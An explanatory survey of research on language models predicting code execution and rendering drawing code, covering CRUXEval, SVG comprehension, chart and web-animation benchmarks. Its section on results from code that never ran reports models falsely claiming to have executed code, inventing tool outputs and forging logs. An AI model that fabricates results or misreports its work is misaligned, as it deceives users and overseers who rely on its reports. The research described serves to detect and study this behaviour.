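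Real errors are not independent, and the formula can underestimate accuracy. On CRUXEval, Code World Model predicted 96.9% of the intermediate states exactly. Its traces had roughly 20 steps, judging by their length in tokens, so the formula would give about 53% correct outputs, but the model got 88%. This is probably because errors cluster. One wrong total makes the totals after it wrong, so a few traces contain many wrong states while most contain none. If all the errors fell in the 12% of traces with a wrong output, about a quarter of the states in those traces would be wrong.

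Accuracy falls as programs have more to do. Spiess and colleagues counted the decisions Python makes before producing an output, such as whether to continue a loop or whether a condition holds. By their method, the call `f([4, 9, 7])` involves six decisions, two for each pass through the loop. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy was 59% with at most one decision and 34% with more than 27. The decline was uneven in between, and Gemini 3 Pro showed none.

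Long traces are hardest to predict when every line must be correct. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) includes a test called TraceEval, in which a model has to predict the trace that a program prints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced only 5.6% of the traces exactly. The score is low partly because the tasks were chosen to be difficult. After tasks that all three of the other model configurations failed were removed, the 75 that those configurations found hardest in each of 14 programming languages were kept, for a total of 1,050.

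### Longer inputs and values inside a loop

*Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (October 2026) is a benchmark of 400 cases drawn from 371 programs in Python and C++. The programs are contest solutions, textbook algorithms and one routine from a software library, rather than short generated functions. Each case has four questions. In two, the model must predict the program's final output, once for an input that leads to a shorter run and once for an input that leads to a longer one. In the other two, it must predict the values of several variables in the longer run, either at a chosen point inside a loop or just after the loop ends. The models had no tools, so they could not run the programs.

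| Model and reasoning setting | Output, shorter input | Output, longer input | Variables inside the loop | Variables after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2% | 64.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
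| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning made the largest difference. Across all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with minimum reasoning. But even at the best setting, the score fell from 93.0% on the shorter inputs to 77.0% on the longer ones, and to below 66% on the intermediate values.

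The length of the run may not be the only cause. A longer input can also send the program down different branches and produce larger numbers, and the benchmark does not separate these effects. In 2,397 paired comparisons on Python programs, the answer went from right to wrong with the longer input in 528 cases and from wrong to right in 147.

One case suggests why a long run can sometimes be easy to predict. The program reads a string of zeros and ones, and its loop updates two counts and a running answer for each character. The shorter input, 00110, takes five passes and prints 9. The longer one repeats 01 501 times, takes 1,002 passes and prints 251,502. After *n* repetitions of 01, the running answer is *n*(*n* + 1), and 501 × 502 is 251,502. A model that spots this pattern in the first few passes can skip the rest. The shortcut helps less with the questions about intermediate values,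 because they ask for three variables at once and a formula for one of them is not enough.

The library routine solves a network-flow problem, and the 30 cases built on it gave 120 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered six correctly, and the other six settings answered none. One routine cannot represent library code in general, but the result is relevant to plotting because a three-line chart script calls matplotlib code that is far longer than the script and does not appear in the prompt.

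### Checking candidate programs by simulating them

The programs in these tests came from other people or other models. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model can also predict the output of code it has just written, and use the prediction to catch its own mistakes.

Their training has two stages. In the first, which resembles Meta's work (several of the researchers are at Meta), they recorded the line-by-line execution of about 30 million functions and had another model explain the records in plain English. They discarded any explanation that ended in the wrong output and trained on the remaining explanations, about 80 million in all. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model received a contest program with its input and predicted what the program would print, earning a reward of +1 if it was correct and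 −1 if it was wrong. Training on the explanations alone raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 48.5% to 75.5% on CRUXEval. After both stages, a version of Code World Model correctly predicted the output of its own contest solutions 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the problem set, compared with 58% to 69% for the version that Meta released.

A contest problem usually comes with a few sample tests, each with an input and the expected output. The model writes up to 20 candidate programs, simulates each on the sample inputs and submits the one it predicts will pass the most tests. Maimon and colleagues report a gain over ordinary solving of 2 to 8 percentage points in their results, but of up to 5.5 points in their introduction. The individual predictions don't have to be very reliable. With three tests and 86.5% accuracy on each, all three predictions for a correct program would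 be right only about 65% of the time, if the errors were independent. But the method only compares candidates, so a correct program can still be chosen after one wrong prediction.

Maimon and colleagues also let the model revise a program when the predicted output differed from the expected one. This raised the share of problems solved on the harder set from 60.8% to 63.2%, compared with 65.3% when the feedback came from running the code. The revisions turned 10.4% of the solutions from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong. The same process lowered the scores of models that had not been trained for it. Qwen3-32B lost 10.6 points on the harder set and 20.1 on the other, and the researchers found that such models often predicted the output wrongly and ignored the feedback. The simulations are also weak on arithmetic such as multiplying large numbers or computing logarithms.

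### Results from code that never ran

A prediction is misleading when a model presents it as the result of running the code. In 2025 Transluce, an AI research lab, reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. In a related case, Halstead and Westover told o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to carry out code exactly as written and report the result. They argue that its written reasoning shows deliberate deception rather than a mistake.

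Models often invent a tool's output because the surrounding software stops before running the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs in which 13 mostly older models gave wrong answers, and found invented tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. Among the proprietary models, 469 of the wrong runs contained no executed tool call. In 462 of those, the model had written its tool request and final answer together. The software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool could run, so the answer contained the result the model expected. The software also affected how often Qwen2.5-14B called tools, from 61% of runs with this setup to 93.5% with another.

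A tool can also run and return nothing useful. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Paturi, 2026) describes 1,024 test items in which the model had to call a tool that always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of the responses, the model either stated a value that the tool had not returned or declined with an invented excuse. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but the rate reached 45.3% when the tool reported success and the value was missing, corrupted or out of date. A data-loading script should therefore stop with an explicit error if its file is empty, because the model may otherwise invent the missing data.

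Newer models seem to invent results less often, though they still do it. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, that model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of prompts that called for a capability it lacked, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models often wrote out fake tool calls and results, as if a command line or database had responded. Anthropic reports that the later Mythos 5.1 makes fewer false claims of completed tasks than previous models. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found invented execution only rarely, and only in smaller models. But R&D World quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 as acknowledging cases of "fabricating research results".

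Coding agents with tools can still misreport what they did with them. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) catalogues 86 incidents in which an agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and 53 in which it forged evidence such as terminal logs. These counts cover only known incidents, so they don't show how common the behaviour is. Because agents can forge logs, even a convincing log in a reply is weak evidence that a script ran. A user can check by looking at the tool calls and outputs that the software itself recorded, or by running the script again.

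### When a prediction is worth having

For an ordinary calculation, running code is usually the better choice even if the model could work out the answer itself. Ran and colleagues gave models 436 problems in atmospheric science and compared answers worked out in prose with the output of short Python programs the models wrote. For models that could code, accuracy differed by no more than about three points, but answering in prose took about 1.5 times as many tokens. On three difficult problems, the prose ran past the output limit before reaching an answer. The longest problem, with 11 parts, needed fewer than 40 lines of Python.

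Prediction is more useful when a run is slow, risky or impossible. Maimon and colleagues mention machine-learning tasks where one run can take nine hours, and programs that cannot run because a part is missing or the right software is not installed. A script that deletes or overwrites files is worth reading carefully before anyone runs it. A model that is right 80% of the time can still pick out the most promising of several candidates, or flag a likely bug early, as long as a real run later checks the prediction.

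A prediction can also make a real run more informative. In one example in *CWM*, the model writes a solution, predicts its outputs for some test inputs and then compares them with what the program returned. If a sales script prints a yearly total of 12,000 when the model had predicted 1,200, either the code or the model's understanding of the data is wrong. Without the prediction, the larger number might have looked fine. A chart script takes only a second or two to run, so there is little reason to rely on predicted values. But the model still has to choose a figure size and decide whether to rotate the labels before the first run, which requires predicting positions and widths as well as values.

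## Predicting what drawing code will look like

Predictions about a picture need a different test from predictions about text: the model gets only the source of a drawing and answers questions that anyone could settle by looking at the render. SVG suits this well because it leaves so little for the renderer to decide. Here is a file of five lines:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100" xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg">
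  <circle cx="40" cy="40" r="24" fill="lightblue" stroke="black" stroke-width="4"/>
  <line x1="58" y1="58" x2="85" y2="85" stroke="black" stroke-width="8"/>
  <path d="M 26 38 Q 28 28 38 26" fill="none" stroke="white" stroke-width="3"/>
</svg>
```

We can tell by arithmetic that the circle and the line overlap by about half a unit. The line starts at (58, 58), which is 18 units to the right of the circle's centre and 18 below it, so the distance between them is √(18² + 18²), or about 25.5. The circle's radius is 24, which would leave a gap of 1.5 units if the outline had no thickness. But the outline is 4 units thick and SVG centres it on the edge of the circle, so the black extends 26 units from the centre.

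Such calculations don't identify the object. A person who sees the render recognises a magnifying glass, with a pale blue lens, a handle that runs down to the right and a white curve for the reflection. A model with only the code has to infer what the three shapes depict together. Without the reflection, the same disc and line could be a lollipop or a table-tennis bat.

### SGP-Bench

*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SGP-Bench, the first large test of this ability. It has 1,085 SVG files, each with four multiple-choice questions about things such as colour, shape, the number of parts and what the drawing shows. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the rendered images, and people checked them. Another 2,400 questions are about programs for computer-aided design. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

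The best model of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 67% on the SVG questions and 74% on the design programs. Its SVG score was 89% for colour, 76% for shape, 58% for counting and 51% for what the drawing shows. Colours are often written in the file, although the model still has to find the right part. GPT-4o scored 79% for what the drawing shows, but it had also written the questions, which may have helped.

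SVG files are common on the web, so a model might remember some of them. To test for this, Qiu and colleagues rewrote the coordinates to move and rotate the drawings slightly, which changed numbers throughout the code but hardly changed the picture. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored 67% when the drawings were shifted and 65% when they were also rotated, so it was not just recalling files word for word. However, the colours and the order of the shapes stayed the same, so the model could still have recognised a familiar type of icon from its code.

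Qiu and colleagues converted 1,000 handwritten digits to SVG and asked the models which digit each file showed. Six models scored between 10% and 13%, when guessing would score 10%. A model can identify circles as eyes in an icon of a face, but a digit has no such parts. The files also trace the outline of each pen stroke, so a 1 is a long, thin loop and a 0 is a rounder one.

In *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about drawings that a model can't answer from a single attribute in the file, because the answers depend on how transformations, groups and layers combine. They trained one small model to turn images into SVG code, and another to do that and also produce images from the code without a renderer. The second model answered more of the questions correctly from code alone. Its images were also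 closer to the true renders than those of a model trained only to produce images, with a similarity score of 86.5 against 80.2.

### Reading the source or looking at the picture

*How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (Zhou, Ban and colleagues, October 2026), from a team based mainly at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared how well a model answers questions from drawing code and from the rendered image. The test used 200 images, ranging from photographs of everyday objects to charts and documents, each with a multiple-choice question. GPT-6-Astra first redrew every image as SVG without knowing the question. In three separate conversations, it then answered 74.0% of the questions correctly from the original image, 69.0% from its own SVG source and 65.0% from the render of that source.

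Counting is easier from source code than from an image. The model counted three buttons in a photograph of a piece of clothing that had four. It counted correctly from its own code, where each button is a separate mark and the texture of the cloth is gone. Text is also easier to read in an SVG file than in a picture, since the file usually stores it as ordinary characters. Code can also help a model judge optical illusions correctly. Qiu and colleagues drew two orange circles of clearly different sizes and surrounded them with other circles, as in a well-known illusion where the two are equal. OpenAI's o1 judged their sizes wrongly from the image but correctly from the code.

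The source's overall lead over the render is less certain. GPT-6-Astra answered 19 questions correctly from the source but not from the render, and 11 the other way round. If the two were equally useful, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five. For images of academic material and of the digital world, the model did better with the source than even with the original image, but these groups have only 23 and 25 questions.

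The loss from redrawing the image is clearer. The model answered 148 questions correctly from the original. When it saw only the render of its copy, it missed 32 of those and correctly answered 14 that it had missed before. Chance alone would produce such a gap only about 1% of the time. The model had to decide what to draw before it knew the question, and vector shapes record fur, faces and cluttered shelves poorly. Zhou and colleagues caution that a changed answer doesn't prove that the detail is missing from the copy, because the model can also guess or reason badly.

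Some facts are harder to see in code than in a picture. *Render-in-the-Loop* (2026) gives the example of shapes that hide one another, which is obvious on the canvas but ambiguous in the text. In the magnifying glass file, moving the circle's code below the white curve's would hide the reflection without changing any number. Code can be a particularly poor guide to how a chart will look, because the plotting library makes more of the decisions. In *From Charts to Code* (2025), Tang, Zhao and colleagues scored charts that GPT-5.2 had edited. The average was 72 out of 100 when they compared the code with a reference, but 33 when they compared the renders.

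GPT-6-Astra was also reading code it had written itself, probably as simple shapes in a sensible order. A file exported from a drawing program can consist of long traced outlines, which are more like the handwritten digits, so the 69% may not hold for other people's files.

### Signs of an inner picture

Zhou and colleagues also examined whether the model has some kind of picture available before it writes any code. They express their hypothesis as

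*I*_h = *D*_h(*z*),

where *z* is an internal representation of the objects in a scene, their properties and their positions. The subscript *h* is the drawing tool, *D*_h is the process of expressing *z* with that tool, and *I*_h is the resulting image. If this is right, drawings of the same request should resemble each other whichever tool the model uses, and a scene should stay the same when the viewpoint changes.

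The drawings did resemble each other. Zhou and colleagues shrank each one to a 16-by-16 grid of grey squares and calculated the correlation between pairs. For pairs of drawings of the same request, the correlation averaged 0.60 when the model used different code-based tools, close to the 0.66 for two separate SVG drawings. It was 0.56 when the model drew one of the two by mouse in a paint program, and 0.01 for drawings of different requests.

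In another experiment, the model had to imagine the Mona Lisa on a canvas of 128 by 128 pixels and report the colour of a single pixel, such as the one at x = 64, y = 40. The researchers asked about each of the 16,384 pixels in a separate conversation, so the model could not see its other answers. Together, the answers form a blurry but recognisable portrait, with a light oval face, dark hair, a dark body and a lighter patch where the hands are. The eyes and mouth are not distinguishable. When the researchers asked for the same pixel again, the colour was identical in 2% to 38% of cases, depending on the subject, but the difference was usually small.

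For the test of viewpoints, the model received the type and rough shape of a room and a list of 7 to 14 pieces of furniture, without positions. It chose an arrangement, drew one wall as SVG, turned six times to draw other walls or return to earlier ones, and finished with a floor plan. The researchers repeated this for 30 rooms and varied how much of the earlier conversation they kept:

| What the model still had | Same furniture when it returned to a wall | Same spatial relations | Furniture on the wall shown in its plan | Same left-to-right order as its plan |
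|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its earlier drawings | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| No earlier drawings | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| No earlier drawings or furniture list | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Only the list and the turns, in a new conversation for each view | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Chance | – | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |

The first column of scores is the number of pieces of furniture that appear in both views of a wall divided by the number that appear in either. After the researchers deleted the drawings and the list, the model still put 99% of the furniture on the wall where its own plan showed it. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for the idea that the model keeps a lasting internal scene.

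A simpler explanation is that the Mona Lisa is one of the most widely described paintings in the world, and a model that has learned where the face and hands are can work out a plausible colour for each pixel. The other subjects included a sunset, an apple and a peace sign, which also have fairly standard layouts. A furnished room has no standard layout, and the separate conversations did not agree when the subject was a room. The share of furniture on the planned wall fell to 24%, slightly below chance.

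Text probably explains why some rooms survived the deletions. A language model retains nothing between calls except what the software sends back to it. The researchers deleted the drawings but kept the model's reasoning, which they could not read. The model may have written there that the sofa stood against the north wall, and later drawn the sofa from that note. Drawing the room from another side would still require some spatial reasoning, but not a stored picture.

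Zhou and colleagues list the retained reasoning among their limitations. They note that the pixel test covers only five subjects, most of the experiments use one model, and they had no access to that model's internal workings. They describe this part of their work as exploratory.

Reasoning in words can do a lot of what people do with mental images. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave 100 people and a range of models 60 puzzles that describe a picture step by step. In one, the reader imagines a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a capital J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. People averaged 2.85 out of 5, GPT-5 scored 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro 3.65. GPT-5's score fell to 2.04 when it was limited to minimal reasoning. Generating an image at each step lowered o3's score from 3.13 to 2.77. McCarty and Morales conclude that language alone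 may be enough for the task, but they do not rule out that the models also use visual knowledge from training on images, or even internal pictures.

In *Visual Features Across Modalities*, Anthropic researchers Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025) looked for evidence inside the network by studying *features*, patterns of internal activity that respond to a particular concept. In Claude Haiku 3.5, one feature responded to eyes in SVG code, in faces made of typed characters and in prose in several languages. The SVG files had no comments or labels that could have identified the eyes. In a separate test, when the researchers artificially strengthened a "cat" feature in a later model, the model added ears and whiskers to a face.

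This recognition depends on the order of the code. In a human-drawn SVG of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature responded to it. One did when the researchers moved the nose after the eyes in the code, which doesn't change the picture if the shapes don't overlap. Tarng and colleagues leave open how far the model pictures and plans a whole image before it draws.

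### Drawing first in order to reason

A model that struggles to work out a picture from words can write code to draw it, have a renderer run the code and look at the result. Menon, Zemel and Vondrick (2024) tried this with GPT-4o in *Whiteboard-of-Thought*. They asked which lowercase letter is a circle with a vertical line touching it on the right and going down. GPT-4o answered "b" when it reasoned in words. With their method, it wrote a short Python script, received the image and read off the correct answer, "q".

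The gains were largest for shapes that are hard to follow in text. On Japanese characters built from typed symbols, accuracy rose from 1.1% with reasoning in words to 73.8% with drawing. On directions for moving around a hexagonal grid, it rose from 8% to 61%. On a square grid, however, drawing lowered accuracy from 98% to 50%. Positions on a square grid are easy to track as pairs of numbers, so drawing mainly added the risk of misreading the picture. In a similar test with digits, most errors came from misreading a picture that was clear enough for a person to read.

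In *MentalThink*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B that can sketch a scene as SVG while reasoning, receive the render and revise the sketch, for up to five turns. On MindCube, a test of reasoning about space from different viewpoints, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 76.0%. On VSI-Bench, another spatial test, it rose from 31.0% to 55.1%, about level with GPT-5. Accuracy barely improved on a third test, MMSI-Bench.

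Much of the improvement came from the training data. On VSI-Bench, training on SVG examples raised the score to 44.4%, and adding ordinary spatial questions raised it to 53.9%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practised over several turns of drawing and looking, added the last 1.2 points. This stage used questions from the training sets of MindCube and VSI-Bench, which may also have helped. The model drew for only 18.5% of simple perception questions, compared with 63.7% of questions that required combining several facts.

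A more controlled comparison used the same teacher model and questions and changed only the form of the reasoning. On MindCube, accuracy was 57.8% with SVG sketches, 42.5% with plain text and 41.1% with lists of boxes. This still doesn't separate the benefit of seeing the sketch from the benefit of writing down the coordinates.

Geometry problems give a better idea of how much the picture itself helps. In *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model to add helpful lines to a diagram in SVG and then look at the result. This raised its score from 19.5% to 30.9%, while ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to 21.8%. An untrained copy scored 34.0% when given the correct drawing, although such a drawing can give away part of the solution. Poor drawings helped little, as GPT-4o scored 19.2% without any drawing and 19.6%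 when an image-editing model added the lines, often in the wrong places.

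## Writing plots, pages and drawings in one pass

A model that answers questions about a finished drawing can take the positions, sizes and colours as given. A model that writes the drawing has to choose them all, and one poor choice can spoil the picture. The same kinds of fault appear in charts, pages and drawings, and none of the examples below would cause an error message:

| Fault | Example | Cause in the code |
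|---|---|---|
| Overlap | A legend covers two bars | The script puts the legend at a fixed spot without checking what is there |
| Clipped text | Long axis labels lose their ends | The labels run past the edge of the figure, and saving the file cuts them off |
| Wrong data | Bars show averages instead of totals | The script groups the right rows but applies the wrong function to them |
| Misplaced element | A "new" badge sits in the corner of the page instead of the corner of its card | The CSS measures the badge's position from the page because no rule ties it to the card |
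| Missing element | A chart with three lines has no legend | The script names each line but never calls the function that draws the legend |
| Wrong layer | Both of a cyclist's legs are in front of the bicycle | The SVG file lists both legs after the frame, so the viewer paints them on top |
| Wrong motion | Four photos slide in together instead of fading in one by one | The code animates position instead of opacity and sets no delay between the photos |

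How often these faults occur depends heavily on the request.

### Charts

*PlotCraft* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on figures drawn from real data files. In half of the 982 tasks the model makes a new figure, and in the other half it corrects a faulty one, so only the first half shows what models can do in one pass. Easy tasks require one standard chart, medium tasks require either a chart that combines several types or a grid of simple charts, and hard tasks require a grid in which every panel combines several types. The model gets written instructions and the data, with no sample image to copy.

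Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each rendered figure. It answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the figure followed the instructions and gave up to two points for each of five aspects of its appearance, such as legible text. Code that crashed scored zero on everything. The table also shows how often the same models' code ran on PandasPlotBench, an older test of simple charts.

| Model | Code ran, PlotCraft | Instructions (out of 4) | Appearance (out of 10) | Code ran, simple charts |
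|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 76% | 1.93 | 4.20 | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 70% | 1.76 | 2.87 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69% | 1.73 | 3.99 | 98% |
| Grok 4 | 65% | 1.63 | 3.66 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | 1.15 | 2.31 | 85% |

Crashes count as zeros, which lowers these averages but explains only part of the low scores. Dividing by the pass rate shows that Claude Opus 4.1's rendered figures earned an average of about 2.5 out of 4 points for following instructions and 5.5 out of 10 for appearance.

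Crowding is one reason grids are harder. If three of the twelve-month sales charts are placed side by side in a figure of the default size, each is about 146 pixels wide instead of 496, given matplotlib's default gaps. The month labels would then be only 11 pixels apart, too close even for three-letter abbreviations. The script has to enlarge the figure, rotate the labels or leave some out, and what works for one panel may not work for the next.

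Zhang and colleagues found overlapping elements and other results of this crowding, as well as grids in the wrong arrangement and charts of the wrong type. Some scripts crashed because they used a property that doesn't exist, or combined two matplotlib features that both control the layout. Among models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, larger ones did much better on the easy tasks but hardly any better on the hard ones.

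A model has less to guess when it is given a picture to copy. In *PlotGen-Bench*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models images of 710 plots of 30 types and asked for code to redraw them. GPT-4o compared each render with the original and scored it from 0 to 100. GPT-5 had the highest average score for still plots, 79.7. Its visible mistakes were mostly errors in colour and style, misplaced elements and missing elements.

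Scores depended heavily on the plotting library. GPT-5 scored 82.7 with matplotlib but only 27.7 with plotnine, a less common Python library that builds charts in layers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models rely too much on the conventions of matplotlib and the closely related seaborn. Judging by the pass rates, the plotnine test had only 19 plots, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but no model scored above 42 with plotnine.

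Changing the type of a chart was also difficult. In 27 cases, the model had to redraw a plot as a different type with the same data, such as turning a bar chart into a line chart. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average score of the six models tested, but it was only 63.0, even though all of its code ran. Animated plots were harder. GPT-5 had the top score, 45.2, although 97% of its programs ran. Some models' programs saved animation files in which nothing moved. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o produced real movement most often, in 74% of cases.

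All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher on both tests.

### Web pages that move

Results for newer models come from *AnimWeb-Bench*, published in November 2026. It contains 124 real pages from Awwwards, a showcase for web design. The model receives the page's images and icons, along with a recording of the page loading that is usually a few seconds long. It then writes a single HTML file that should look and move the same way. A browser records the result for comparison.

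In older tests, models copy a single screenshot of a much simpler page. A page in Design2Code has 158 HTML tags on average, compared with 1,196 in *AnimWeb-Bench*. Such simple pages probably no longer separate the strongest models, since some of those models already reproduce the still appearance of the larger pages fairly well. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for five of the 14 models. The first four score columns compare still frames from the two recordings, and the last four compare how the parts of the page move and change.

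| Model | Structure | Text | Colour | CLIP, whole frame | Position | Size | Velocity | CLIP, moving parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
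| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Astra had the best score in every column, but all four of its animation scores were below 0.46. The velocity score shows how strict the comparison is. If a part of the page moves with speed *s*₁ in the original and *s*₂ in the copy, and θ is the angle between the two directions, then

V = max(0, ½ (cos θ + min(*s*₁, *s*₂) / max(*s*₁, *s*₂))).

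A photo that moves in the correct direction at half the correct speed scores 0.75. One that moves at the correct speed but perpendicular to the correct path scores 0.5, and one that stands still when it should move scores 0.

The total also falls when parts are missing or extra. A program adds up the scores of the matched parts and divides the sum by the number of parts in both recordings, counting each matched pair once. Suppose each recording has four parts, but only three match, with a score of 0.8 each. The unmatched part in each recording counts separately, so the total is 2.4 / 5, or 0.48. Some parts may therefore move more than half correctly even when the animation score is 0.45.

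Because of this difference in method, the still and moving scores are not directly comparable. Comparing pages with each other gives better evidence that motion itself is the problem. On pages where elements only appear or fade in, the 14 models had an average velocity score of 0.33. On pages where elements travel or rotate, it fell to 0.19, although the structure scores were almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.46. Models also did badly on fast, continuous changes such as flipping cards and running counters, but the still scores for those pages were also lower, so the pages may be harder in general.

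One possible reason for the low scores is that many of the models could not see the motion properly. GPT-6 Astra and the Claude models received two frames per second, so a card flip that takes a third of a second can fall entirely between two frames. Gemini 3.8 Flash received the full video and still scored lower, but it was also weaker on still appearance, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether full video helps.

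Two attempts at the same page illustrate these numbers. In the original, two clusters of photos rotate in opposite corners of the screen, then a paragraph appears, and the headline emerges line by line from behind a mask. Claude Fable 5.1 merged the clusters into a single diagonal strip that drifts across the page. GPT-6 Sol reproduced the headline's mask, but its photos appear as small fans of cards that do not rotate. It also changed the order, showing the photos before the menu and the paragraph after the headline.

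### Geometric figures

Simple geometry can be difficult when the drawing tool works in small steps. In turtle graphics, which schools use to teach programming, a cursor follows commands such as "forward 50" and "left 30" and leaves a line behind it. *TURTLEAI* (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2026) tested more than 20 models by giving them an image and asking for Python code to reproduce it. The 823 tasks consist of 102 real exercises for children in grades 3 to 6, hand-drawn versions of all 102, and 619 synthetic tasks. Differences in size, position and line width don't count as errors.

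Most models solved fewer than 30% of the real exercises. OpenAI's o3 did best with 40.2%, followed by o4-mini with 36.3%, while GPT-5 solved 27.5%. On all 823 tasks, the best model without special training was o4-mini with 15.9%. It solved 28% of the hand-drawn images, compared with 9% for o3 and 1% for GPT-5. These models are also from 2025 or earlier.

In turtle graphics, each line starts where the previous one ended, so errors carry forward. If the cursor moves *n* times by a distance *s* and turns by an angle θ after each move, the distance between its first and last positions is

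*s* · |sin(*n*θ/2) / sin(θ/2)|.

For a twelve-sided shape with sides of 50 units, the correct turn is 30 degrees, and the formula gives a gap of zero, so the shape closes. A turn of 31 degrees leaves a visible gap of about 20 units. In SVG, by contrast, a wrong coordinate usually moves only one point and doesn't affect the other shapes.

Python can calculate the angle as 360/12, which avoids that mistake. A spiral never closes, so it has no such rule, and the model has to judge from the image how much each side grows. Spirals were the hardest of the six task types for all the models that Wen and colleagues compared in detail, and basic shapes were the easiest.

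Wen and colleagues also examined the failures of three models by hand. GPT-4o most often misjudged how the parts of a figure related to each other, or got the overall shape right but missed details such as angles. Training Qwen2-VL-72B on synthetic examples raised its success rate on the real exercises from about 12% to 35%. The training mainly reduced programming errors and left mistakes in visual perception and spatial reasoning largely unchanged. For example, models shown a square with a piece cut out might describe and draw an ordinary square.

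### Exceptions to a pattern

In *Pattern over Pixels*, Nguyen, Chaparro and Mastropaolo (2026) measured that tendency on web pages. They took 30 real pages with repeated elements, such as a column of cards of equal width, and changed one element to 80%, 90%, 110% or 120% of its normal size. They gave the model a screenshot of the altered page and the HTML with that one value left blank. They asked it to fill in the number and told it that the number was a multiple of ten. The HTML still showed 100% for the neighbouring elements.

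| Model | Cards: correct | Cards: answered 100% | Text size: correct | Text size: answered 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 5.3 | 69% | 26% | 14% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 14% | 82% | 1% | 96% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 8% | 69% | 10% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8% | 83% | 9% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 88% | 6% | 88% |

Part of the problem is probably that models can't see the changes clearly. They were more likely to answer 100% when the change was small, and changes in text size are harder to see than changes in card width. But some models saw the difference and ignored it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 calculated that one card was about 118% of the normal width, rounded this to 120%, and then answered 100% to match the other cards. The models in bluffbench made a similar mistake when they described the trend they expected instead of the one in the plot.

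Longer reasoning went with fewer answers of 100%. ChatGPT 5.3 answered without reasoning in 56% of cases, and 93% of those answers were 100%. With moderate reasoning, the share of 100% answers fell to 41%, but only 21% of all answers were correct. The model chose how long to reason, so easier cases may not have been spread evenly across the amounts of reasoning.

The task may exaggerate the bias. The prompt asked for the value that would recreate a named group of elements, such as four stacked cards, and that wording could suggest that they should match. A model that writes a whole page from a screenshot also doesn't have the neighbours' widths as text until it has written them. Still, a designer who makes one card wider on purpose should check that card first in the copy.

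### Free drawing and the pelican test

For a free drawing, the model has to supply the object's appearance itself. *A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and two earlier OpenAI models, none of which had access to images, on simple shapes, single objects and whole scenes. The models wrote code for matplotlib, turtle graphics and two other drawing tools. Their drawings matched the descriptions best for shapes, less well for objects and worst for scenes. The models could draw a row of bicycles or a car-shaped cake, but they had trouble with textures, exact shapes and places where objects touch. Digits were difficult for every model with every tool.

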